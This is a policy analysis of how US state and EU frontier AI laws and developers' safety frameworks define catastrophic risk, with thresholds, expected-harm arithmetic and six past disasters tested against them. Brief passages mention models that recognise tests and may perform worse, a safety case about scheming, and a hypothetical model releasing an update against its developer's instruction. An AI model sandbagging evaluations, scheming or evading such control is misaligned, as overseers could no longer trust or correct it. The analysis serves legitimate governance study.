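This power would correct only the first kind of drift. The bill requires the official to consider advances in algorithms and to cover the models that present catastrophic risk. But if better algorithms made a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations dangerous, the official could not lower the threshold to cover it. A mistaken increase might also be hard to undo, since reversing it would arguably count as a decrease. Sponsors may have wanted to assure small companies that regulators could not suddenly cover them. A limit on how far or how fast the threshold could fall would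 have given those companies much of that assurance.

The EU's system is the most flexible. The Commission can raise or lower the 10^25 threshold, or add other benchmarks, through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. So far the pressure has mostly been to raise the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted it higher to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported revising the threshold and giving providers a way to rebut the presumption.

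The Commission's research arm published studies on the subject in October 2025, and LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among that year's priorities. The Commission postponed work on the other criteria for systemic risk. It can raise or lower the threshold to keep it up to date, but *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that by April it had still not committed to a change, although tens of models were expected to pass the threshold within months.

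The EU's definition can also come to cover fewer models without any change to the 10^25 threshold, because its standard rises as the most advanced models improve. A provider whose model passes the threshold could argue that it is no longer near the frontier. If such arguments succeeded, the Commission would no longer have to oversee many harmless models, but it would also lose oversight of some that are still dangerous.

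### A first filter and its rivals

The best case for compute thresholds gives them a limited role. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends them as an initial filter, used alongside other measures and updated regularly. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* argues that they can justify a closer look and some precautions, but should not settle high-stakes decisions. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by the expert group that Governor Newsom convened, describes useful thresholds as a compromise between what policymakers care about and what they can measure.

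The defence of a computing-power threshold as a first filter works only if someone then examines the models it catches. Catching harmless models is acceptable if a regulator can exempt them afterwards, but nobody will examine a dangerous model that the filter misses. This favours a low threshold with exemptions, which is roughly what the EU has. The US states set a higher threshold and gave their officials no power to add a model below it. The July FRONTIER Act would make this problem worse over time by allowing the threshold to be raised but not lowered.

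A capability test would avoid many of the gaps. If a model could guide a beginner through making a pathogen, it would be covered whether its ability came from a huge training run, distillation or a clever algorithm. The EU's formal test is already based on capability, and high compute creates a presumption that a model meets it. But a developer would have to test its model to find out whether the law applied. Thousands of small companies might have to run expensive biological and cyber tests to prove they were exempt, and a low score could mean only that the testers had not tried hard enough.

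In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for regulating companies instead of individual models. They proposed triggers based on the developer, such as its spending on AI research and development. A company that qualified would have duties covering its whole operation, so it could not escape them by distilling a model or keeping one training run small. These duties could also address dangers that arise inside a laboratory before it releases anything.

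The main weakness of using computing power as a stand-in for danger is that abilities spread to other companies. Epoch found in October 2026 that the best open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, was only six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capability. A rule aimed at the biggest spenders would cover a new hacking ability when it first appeared, but might not cover the cheaper model that made it available to everyone half a year later.

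The current US laws impose their heavier duties only on developers that exceed both a computing-power threshold and a revenue threshold. If exceeding either one were enough, the duties would also cover a rich company's distilled models and an enormous model from a new laboratory with little revenue. They would also cover large companies with only trivial models, unless lawmakers replaced total revenue with spending on AI development.

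## How developers and researchers measure a risk against the legal line

Once a developer passes the computing and revenue thresholds, it has to judge whether its model poses a catastrophic risk. California, New York and Illinois specify how large the harm would have to be, but not how probable it would have to be. The risk must be "foreseeable and material", and each large developer sets its own capability thresholds for deciding when a model poses such a risk. One company could decide to act at a 1 in 100 chance of a disaster and another at 1 in 100,000, and neither would have to publish its figure.

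Other safety laws also use vague words for probability, but regulators usually add a number. US aviation rules require the worst kinds of aircraft failure to be "extremely improbable", which official guidance defines as about one failure per billion flight hours. None of the three states has issued guidance like this for AI.

### Severity levels in developers' own frameworks

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all published safety frameworks before these laws existed. The current voluntary versions are OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). OpenAI has also written a *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with the new laws. The frameworks differ greatly in their severity levels and in their baselines, meaning the situations developers compare a model with to estimate how much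 danger it adds.

| Source | Harm of concern | Baseline for added danger |
|---|---|---|
| State laws | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | Not specified |
| OpenAI, voluntary | Thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Tools available in 2021, for biological and chemical weapons |
| OpenAI, for compliance | More than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage | The same |
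| Anthropic, voluntary | Existential threats or destabilized global systems; for new biological and chemical weapons, events at least as bad as COVID-19 | The best AI models of 2023, for those new weapons |
| Google DeepMind | "Severe" harm, with no figures | A world without generative AI, for misuse |

OpenAI's voluntary threshold is at least 40 times as high as the state laws' in number of people and at least 200 times as high in money. Anthropic's is higher still, since COVID-19 killed at least 7 million people. Anthropic says in a footnote that it uses "catastrophic risk" in its "plain meaning" and deals with statutory definitions in separate documents. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported the first of these documents on December 19. OpenAI (2026) published its own compliance document on May 28.

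Google DeepMind has two levels of harm, "significant" and "severe", but its glossary defines neither word. In the review *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a researcher at the policy institute GovAI welcomed the lower level because it lets the company act earlier. But the researcher pointed out that the two thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons differ only in whether they use "significant" or "severe".

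OpenAI's compliance document comes closest to the legal definition but leaves out serious injuries. A chemical release that killed 10 people and blinded 200 would meet the states' threshold but not OpenAI's. The omission may not matter much, because OpenAI presents the figures as an example of what the document covers, not as a complete definition.

OpenAI's capability thresholds hardly changed when the severity level fell from thousands of people to 50, which is harder to explain. The middle tier for biological and chemical weapons in the compliance document repeats the "High" threshold in the *Preparedness Framework* almost word for word. A model meets either one if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats. One threshold may suit both severity levels, since a model that can help with a small attack can often help with a large one. But a weaker model might contribute to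 the smaller disaster without reaching that tier, and OpenAI does not explain why it has ruled this out.

Keeping two documents also affects enforcement, because California can penalize a developer for breaching the framework it publishes under the law. The February complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex relied on the *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI could now object to a similar complaint on the grounds that it has named a different document as its legal framework. Anthropic likewise describes its scaling policy as voluntary. The GovAI reviewer thought separate documents unnecessary and was tentatively glad that Google had not adopted the same approach.

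### Nobody states an acceptable probability

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) grades the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Several criteria concern risk tolerance, the most risk a company will accept. This should combine a probability with a severity. For example, a company could promise to keep the yearly chance of an event that kills more than 50 people below 1 in 10,000.

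Every company scored below 25 percent on defining its risk tolerance. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company that matched the highest score on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so most could improve a great deal by adopting practices that other companies already use.

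The study graded only documents, and a company may be more careful in private than it promises in public. The criteria follow an earlier proposal by one of its authors, Siméon Campos, and other experts might have weighted them differently. The scores are somewhat out of date because the 2026 frameworks came out later, but the probability is still missing. OpenAI now says it estimates the probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It does not publish the probability it would accept, and its decision on whether a model has reached a threshold reflects "a holistic judgment".

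Companies are understandably reluctant to put a number on the risk they accept, because any estimate would be rough. If a company admitted to accepting a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing 1,000 people, the figure would appear in headlines and perhaps in court. But a company that releases a model has accepted some level of risk whether or not it publishes a number. Stelling and colleagues argue that an explicit tolerance also lets others see when a company later relaxes its standards.

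A developer can argue that a system is safe without defining how severe a harm it has ruled out. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's case that a model could not cause "severe harm" by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The reviewers found no definition of severe harm in it, so they built one from New York's RAISE Act and a scale used by Britain's National Protective Security Authority. Their threshold was losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties, all from a single incident. The dollar figure matches New York's, but the death figure comes from the British scale and is twice New York's.

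### Expected harm as a common unit

In July 2026 Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, proposed a way to compare companies that describe danger so differently. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, they would convert each company's threshold into expected harm, the average harm per year. The calculation starts with a set of scenarios, each specifying an attacker, a target and a method. For each scenario,

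expected harm = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × average harm from a success.

An analyst estimates the harm in each scenario twice, once for a world without AI and once for a world with the model. The difference is the harm that the model adds, and the analyst sums it over all the scenarios. The analyst then multiplies the total by a factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for public access through an online service, less than 1 for access limited to vetted customers, and may be more than 1 for a model that anyone can download.

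The chance of success is hard to observe directly, so the proposal relies on indicators such as test scores. A good indicator resembles the real danger, has been checked by outsiders, and is hard enough that some leading models fail. For cyberattacks, Anterola and colleagues chose a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, never finished it in ten attempts. Of two models released that April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished two of ten attempts, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview finished three of ten in an early evaluation and six of ten in a later one. The proposal would require stronger safeguards for any model that completes the attack even once within a fixed computing budget.

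A shared threshold for cyber risk would have treated the two April models, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, alike. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 "High" for cyber risk and added safeguards. Mythos Preview did better on the test but triggered no requirements under Anthropic's voluntary policy, which had no cyber threshold. Anthropic may still have taken precautions, and its separate compliance framework does grade models for cyber risk.

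#### Where the unit departs from the law

Anterola and colleagues calculate that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion to the global cost of cybercrime, starting from an estimate of $500 billion a year. They describe their inputs as illustrative, and the $500 billion could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The $68 billion doesn't account for any help the model gives to defenders.

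Even if the $68 billion were exact, it would not show that the model posed a catastrophic risk in the legal sense, because it is a total for a whole year and the states' billion-dollar threshold applies to a single incident. About 73 percent of it comes from common crimes such as phishing, most of which cost each victim fairly little. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and use $1 billion only as a rough point of reference. A model could therefore add tens of billions in losses every year without meeting the legal definition.

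One group of researchers could not set a threshold for biological weapons because sophisticated attacks have been so rare that there is no record to check their estimates against. They estimate an attack's chance of success by dividing it into six stages, from choosing a pathogen to avoiding detection, and multiplying the chances of success at each. If a model raises the chance at the planning stage from 50 to 100 percent, the overall chance doubles. But if the attacker has only a 1 percent chance of producing the weapon, the overall chance still cannot exceed 1 percent.

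This is reassuring only while the laboratory work stays difficult, and the paper cites evidence that AI and automation are making it easier. The biological scenarios also involve far more than 50 deaths, so a threshold based on them would exclude smaller attacks that the state laws cover.

### Is half a death a year "material"?

Suppose the annual chance that somebody releases a pathogen that kills 1,000 people is 0.10 percent, and a new model raises it to 0.15 percent.

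- Without the model: 0.0010 × 1,000 = 1 expected death a year.
- With the model: 0.0015 × 1,000 = 1.5 expected deaths a year.
- Added by the model: 0.5 expected deaths a year.

The legal threshold of more than 50 people applies to a single event, and this attack would kill 1,000, about twenty times as many. The expected harm of half a death a year cannot be compared with that threshold because it is an average over many years, nearly all of which would have no attack. A fault that kills one person every two years would have the same average but would never meet the definition. Expected harm therefore cannot replace the severity threshold and can only help to decide whether a risk that already meets it is "material".

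The added chance is 0.05 percentage points, or 1 in 2,000 a year. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's benchmark for serious damage to a reactor core is lower, at 1 in 10,000 a year for each reactor. Such damage can occur without killing anyone, as it did at Three Mile Island. By that comparison, 1 in 2,000 is high for an event that kills 1,000 people, though a developer could fairly call it unlikely.

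US transport officials value preventing one death at roughly $14 million, so avoiding half a death a year is worth about $7 million. A company with more than $500 million in revenue could afford to spend that on testing and safeguards. On cost too, then, the risk seems material for a law that mainly requires planning, though it would be a weaker basis for shutting a model down. The July FRONTIER Act would have auditors weigh such a risk against the model's benefits, but it sets no maximum probability either.

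The developer has a better argument about whether the model would "materially contribute" to the deaths. If an attack happened, there would be only a one in three chance, on the figures alone, that the model had made the difference, because 0.05 is a third of 0.15. US courts in some drug and toxic chemical cases have looked for evidence that exposure more than doubled the risk, and this model raises it by only half. But the statutes do not require the model to be the decisive cause, and investigators might find records of what the attacker asked it. A developer assessing the risk in advance has no such records, so it should not dismiss the risk just because most attacks would have happened anyway.

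### Where the estimate can be steered

A developer that wants a lower number can often get one without making the model any safer.

The baseline is the easiest part to change. Suppose rival models have already raised the yearly chance of the attack from 0.10 to 0.14 percent. The new model's 0.15 percent still means 0.5 added deaths a year compared with a world without AI, but only 0.1 compared with a world that already has the rivals' models. Google DeepMind's thresholds use a world without generative AI as the baseline, but the company may consider what other publicly available models can do when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

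This reasoning has some merit, since withholding a model protects few people if an equally capable one is easily available. But if every developer reasons this way, each can call the risk it adds trivial while the total risk keeps rising. The state laws partly limit this argument, since a developer cannot use their exclusion for public information to excuse providing dangerous instructions on the grounds that a rival's chatbot would also provide them. The laws do not settle which baseline applies to other kinds of help.

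The choice of scenario can hide a risk even when the arithmetic is correct. If the same model also adds a 1 in 200 yearly chance of an attack that kills 60 people, that adds 0.3 expected deaths a year. This is fewer than the 1,000-death attack adds, but the smaller attack is ten times as likely and would still meet the legal definition. A developer that modelled only the larger attack would miss this risk.

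Test results also depend on choices about how to run the test. A model that completes a simulated attack 5 percent of the time has about a 60 percent chance of failing all ten attempts, but only an 8 percent chance of failing all fifty. Anterola and colleagues try to prevent a single lucky success from deciding the result by requiring the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, but with their method one success always puts it there. Setting the number of attempts in advance is more effective. The computing budget also needs to be set in advance, because raising it from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance on such attacks by up to 59 percent.

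Results close to a threshold need careful interpretation. In one of Anthropic's trials, Claude Opus 4.5 raised people's scores on biological protocols by a factor of 1.97, just below the threshold of 2 that the company had set beforehand. The trial was small and had no published margin of error, so the true effect could easily have been above or below 2. Some models can also recognize when they are being tested and may perform worse as a result.

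### What outside auditors could check

An auditor cannot verify the probability of an attack that has never happened, but can more easily examine many of the inputs to that estimate. With access to the model, an auditor could repeat the tests, confirm that the developer set the thresholds before seeing the results, and look for discarded runs. The auditor could also redo the calculation with a different baseline or an extra scenario. If a risk looks acceptable only when compared with rivals' models, the public report should disclose that.

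Claims about safeguards are especially suitable for auditing. By Anterola and colleagues' figures, the added cyber harm would fall to $1 billion a year only if a developer cut dangerous use to about 1.5 percent of its level under public access. An auditor could test whether restricted access comes close to that reduction by measuring how often false identities pass identity checks, how often jailbreaks work, and how easily someone can take over an approved customer's account.

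California's law does not require such audits. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Anthropic has since called for federal rules requiring developers to test their models and publish summaries of the results, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Illinois will require audits from 2028, but its law gives auditors no figure for deciding whether, for example, a 1 in 2,000 chance of 1,000 deaths is too high.

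## Past disasters tested against the AI definitions

No court has yet decided whether a real disaster meets one of the AI definitions, so the rest of this section is a thought experiment using six events in which AI played no part. For each one, the question is whether the harm would count if a frontier model had materially contributed in some plausible role. The state laws define a risk, so the question under them is strictly whether a developer that foresaw the event should have planned for it as a catastrophic risk.

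### The Tokyo subway attack

On March 20, 1995, members of the Aum Shinrikyo cult released the nerve gas sarin on three Tokyo subway lines during the morning rush. Jiji Press's *Tokyo Sarin Attack Victims Remembered on 31st Anniversary* (2026) reports 14 dead and more than 6,000 injured. Older accounts give 12 or 13 deaths, and Kanagawa Prefectural Police's *オウム真理教について* notes that another victim died in March 2020. The injury count depends on the method. The police received 6,226 injury reports, while the Public Security Intelligence Agency's *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks* counts the more than 5,800 people who received relief payments.

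Most of the victims in these totals had mild symptoms, but the state laws count only deaths and serious injuries. Byers (2014), in *Deliberate chemical attack*, counts 12 dead, 54 severely injured and 980 moderately affected. The dead and severely injured total 66, not far above the fifty-person threshold. Adding the 54 to the newer figure of 14 deaths could count someone twice, since people who died later may have been among the severely injured.

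The attack meets the other conditions easily. Sarin is a chemical weapon, so a model that gave the cult expert help in making it would fall under the weapons pathway. The attackers struck five train cars, but a court would very probably call that a single incident because they did so on one morning under one plan. The number of victims is enough without an estimate of property damage.

A broader view of "serious injury" would greatly raise the count. In *The Tokyo subway sarin attack has long-term effects on survivors*, Sugiyama, Matsuoka and colleagues (2020) analysed questionnaires that 747 survivors completed between 2000 and 2009. Nearly 80 percent reported that their eyes tired easily, and about 35 percent had signs of post-traumatic stress. The survey covered only 12 percent of survivors, and people who still felt ill may have been more likely to take part. Even so, only 34 more serious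 injuries would meet the threshold of 100 in SB 3444, the proposed Illinois liability shield.

### The anthrax letters

In autumn 2001 someone mailed anthrax spores to US media offices and two senators. *Investigation of Bioterrorism-Related Anthrax, United States, 2001* found 22 cases, five of them fatal, counting only people with a matching illness and a laboratory-confirmed infection. *Anthrax-Contaminated Facilities* (Simpson 2005) counts 23. Even if every case was serious, there were too few to meet any of the casualty thresholds, so the attack could qualify only through property damage.

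The best-documented estimate of the clean-up cost is $320 million. Security Magazine's *White Powder Threats Continue to Today* (2012) reports that researchers at Concordia University in Montreal calculated it from government audits and other records, which showed that 26 buildings were tested and seven decontaminated. Government Executive's *After 9/11, anthrax attacks seemed too natural* (2011) reports an FBI estimate of $1 billion, which would meet SB 3444's threshold of at least $1 billion but not that of the state laws, which require more than $1 billion.

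The lower estimate seems more reliable because it fits the known bills. The largest postal building in Washington cost $130 million to clean, the Environmental Protection Agency spent $41.7 million, and Simpson reports more than $200 million for all postal facilities. The cost also depended on the cleanup standard. Simpson explains that nobody had established a safe level of anthrax, so officials required that no test spores grow in any sample taken after treatment. A looser standard would have lowered the cost of the same attack and so made it less "catastrophic" in law.

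Anthrax is a biological weapon, so the attack clearly meets the pathway requirement. The single-incident rule is harder to satisfy, because Simpson describes three releases over several weeks. The "scheme, or course of conduct" wording that California dropped would have covered all the letters together. Contamination that closes a building is fairly clearly property damage, and one private building was still closed four years later, but the cost of antibiotics for thousands of people is not property damage. The attack therefore doesn't meet the state laws' definitions on the $320 million estimate, and might not even on a higher one.

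### NotPetya, CrowdStrike and lost business

NotPetya was malicious software that spread from Ukraine to companies around the world in June 2017 and made their computers unusable. The US and British governments blamed the Russian military. Andy Greenberg reported in *Wired* in 2018 that a White House assessment put the damage at more than $10 billion. The total was rough, and the losses companies reported to investors combined repair costs with lost sales.

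On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike accidentally caused an outage by sending customers a faulty update, which crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers by Microsoft's estimate. Parametrix, a firm that models outages for insurers, estimated that the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion. The outage's losses exceed $1 billion if every kind of loss counts.

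NotPetya would probably fall outside the state definition, despite being one of the most expensive cyberattacks in history, because the state laws cover a cyberattack only if the model conducts it without meaningful human oversight. A model's most natural role in NotPetya would have been to help the hackers write the software, and people planned and launched the attack. Nobody could control the software once it spread, but that does not mean the model acted unsupervised. The result would change if the model had launched the attack itself.

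Suppose a model had written the faulty CrowdStrike update and engineers had approved it. A careless update is not a cyberattack or any of the listed crimes, so no pathway would apply. If the model had released the update after its developer told it to wait, the state could argue that the model had evaded control.

Each event had thousands of victims but a single cause, so each was probably a single incident.

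#### Is lost business "damage to, or loss of, property"?

The kind of loss matters most for CrowdStrike, because the computers mostly survived and companies lost money from being unable to use them, which insurers call business interruption. The state could argue that this loss counts because California's definition covers intangible property, and a contract with a customer can be a form of intangible property. An airline that had to cancel flights and refund tickets lost something of value that it already held.

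Lost income alone probably does not count, because the definition requires damage to property or loss of it, and a sale that a company never made was not its property. Property insurers likewise usually treat lost income as a consequence of damage and cover it separately. During the COVID-19 pandemic, most US courts refused to treat a closed restaurant's lost income as "direct physical loss" of property. Those decisions are only partial guidance, because the AI laws do not require the loss to be physical.

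On this reading, NotPetya still meets the billion-dollar threshold. Wiped data and ruined systems are damaged property, and they need to account for only a little over a tenth of the $10 billion. Merck, the drug company, reported about $260 million in lost sales for 2017 and $285 million in manufacturing and recovery costs. Not all of the $285 million was property damage, but the split suggests that a tenth is a modest assumption.

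The CrowdStrike outage probably falls short. Even if each of the 8.5 million affected computers took an hour of a technician's time at $100 an hour, the repairs would have cost $850 million.

### Romance scams and faulty ignition switches

In a romance scam, a thief pretends to be in love with someone online and then asks for money. Nearly 70,000 people reported such scams to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in 2022, with total losses of $1.3 billion and a median loss of $4,400. The FTC adds up complaints without checking each one, but many victims never report, so the true total was probably higher. Different criminals ran these scams, but suppose that one model had run them all without supervision.

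The losses exceed $1 billion, and they clearly meet the pathway requirement because the state list includes theft by false pretense, which Davis Wright Tremaine summarizes as "fraud". Any sensible reading of lost property would also include money that a victim sends to a thief. But a court would probably see tens of thousands of separate thefts, which would not satisfy the single-incident rule.

SB 3444 has no such rule, so the losses could be added together. A plaintiff might argue that the drafters left out money on purpose, because the bill covers "damages to rights in property" while another bill in the Illinois General Assembly covered "rights in money or property". That argument seems weak, because money is ordinarily a kind of property. If the combined losses counted, a developer that met the bill's conditions would be immune from claims by all 70,000 victims.

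General Motors sold cars with an ignition switch that could slip out of position while the car was moving, which cut the engine and disabled the airbags. The company first linked 13 deaths to the fault. A compensation fund it set up in 2014 eventually accepted claims for 124 deaths and 275 injuries, 18 of them of the most severe kind. The fund used a legal test of causation, which is less strict than the engineering judgment behind GM's own figure.

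Suppose that a model designed the switch and engineers approved it. The case would fall outside the state laws because a design error is not a listed pathway and because the deaths, though well over fifty, happened in separate crashes over about a decade. The 124 deaths would meet the threshold in SB 3444, but that bill covers only weapons and conduct without meaningful human intervention, so the engineers' approval would exclude the case. If nobody had checked the design and the error amounted to criminal negligence, the developer might have qualified for immunity, so a company could have been legally better off leaving a dangerous design unchecked.

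### The verdicts

The table uses the narrower readings above, which count only severe injuries and exclude lost income. A "yes" under SB 3444 means the harm is large enough for the developer to seek immunity. The OpenAI column uses the severity level in the company's voluntary framework, and the EU column shows whether a provider should treat this type of event as a systemic risk.

| Event and the model's supposed role | State laws | SB 3444 | OpenAI's severe harm | EU systemic risk |
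|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo attack: helped make the gas | Yes (66 victims) | No | No | Yes |
| Anthrax letters: helped make the weapon | No (damage too small) | No | No | Yes |
| NotPetya: helped the hackers | No (people ran the attack) | No | No | Yes |
| CrowdStrike: wrote an update that engineers approved | No (no pathway) | No | No | Arguable |
| Romance scams: ran them unsupervised | Probably not (separate incidents) | Probably | No | Probably |
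| Ignition switch: designed it, engineers approved | No (no pathway) | No | No | Probably not |

None of the six events comes close to OpenAI's threshold of thousands of victims or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. NotPetya cost about $10 billion, while "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion. Even the FTC's highest estimate for all fraud against US consumers in 2023, adjusted for unreported losses, was about $158 billion. OpenAI says its safeguards also address many smaller harms, so it would not necessarily ignore these events.

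The document that OpenAI wrote to comply with the new laws gives different results. Its threshold of 50 counts only deaths, so the Tokyo attack, which killed 14, would fall below it. It also refers to $1 billion of "property damages or losses", which could be read to include lost business. On that reading, the CrowdStrike outage would exceed OpenAI's dollar threshold but not California's.

Most of the EU results are "yes" because the EU's code of practice requires providers to assess chemical, biological and cyber risks regardless of the number of victims. The CrowdStrike fault is harder to classify. It spread at scale, but a systemic risk must be specific to highly capable models, and a weak model or a human engineer can also write a bad update. The Commission could reply that companies would let only a very capable model write security software. The ignition switch defect is also not specific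 to highly capable models, and its harm was confined to one manufacturer's cars.

### Changing one element at a time

If the states raised their threshold from more than 50 people to 100, only the result for Tokyo would change. Tokyo's 66 deaths and severe injuries would fall short, and none of the six events would clearly meet the state definition. A court could still find that Tokyo qualified by counting some of its 980 moderate injuries as serious. The definition of "serious injury" therefore matters at least as much as the choice between 50 and 100.

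If the definitions added up harms over a year, they would include the romance scams, whose $1.3 billion in reported losses all fell within 2022. They would still exclude the anthrax letters, because the $320 million estimate already covers every release. They would also exclude the ignition switch, because its 124 deaths and 18 gravest injuries average about 14 a year over a decade, and it would still lack a required pathway.

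Gomez and colleagues propose grouping incidents that share a root cause within a set period. That would link the crashes more sensibly than going by the calendar, but the period would have to be long, because a product can kill a few people a year for a decade.

A yearly total could also change the result for Aum Shinrikyo under SB 3444. The cult killed eight people with sarin in the city of Matsumoto less than nine months before the Tokyo attack. Kyodo News' *9 out of 10 Aum crime victims apply for gov't relief* (2010) reported that the government had paid relief for 25 deaths and 101 disabled people across all the cult's crimes. If one model had helped with both gas attacks, their combined victims could well have exceeded 100. SB 3444 already allows the victims to be counted together in this way, so the second attack might have given the developer immunity it lacked after the first.

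Inflation changes the dollar threshold more slowly. At 3 percent a year, prices rise by a factor of 1.03^20, or about 1.81, between 2025 and 2045. A threshold fixed at $1 billion would then be worth

$1 billion ÷ 1.81 ≈ $554 million in 2025 money.

To keep its original value, the $1 billion threshold would have to rise to about $1.81 billion by 2045. If the $320 million clean-up after the anthrax letters is measured in 2001 prices, the same work would have cost roughly $580 million in 2025 and would cost about $1.05 billion in 2045. A similar attack in 2045 would therefore just exceed the fixed threshold, and would count as a catastrophe if a court accepted all the letters as a single incident. It would still be too small under a threshold indexed to inflation.
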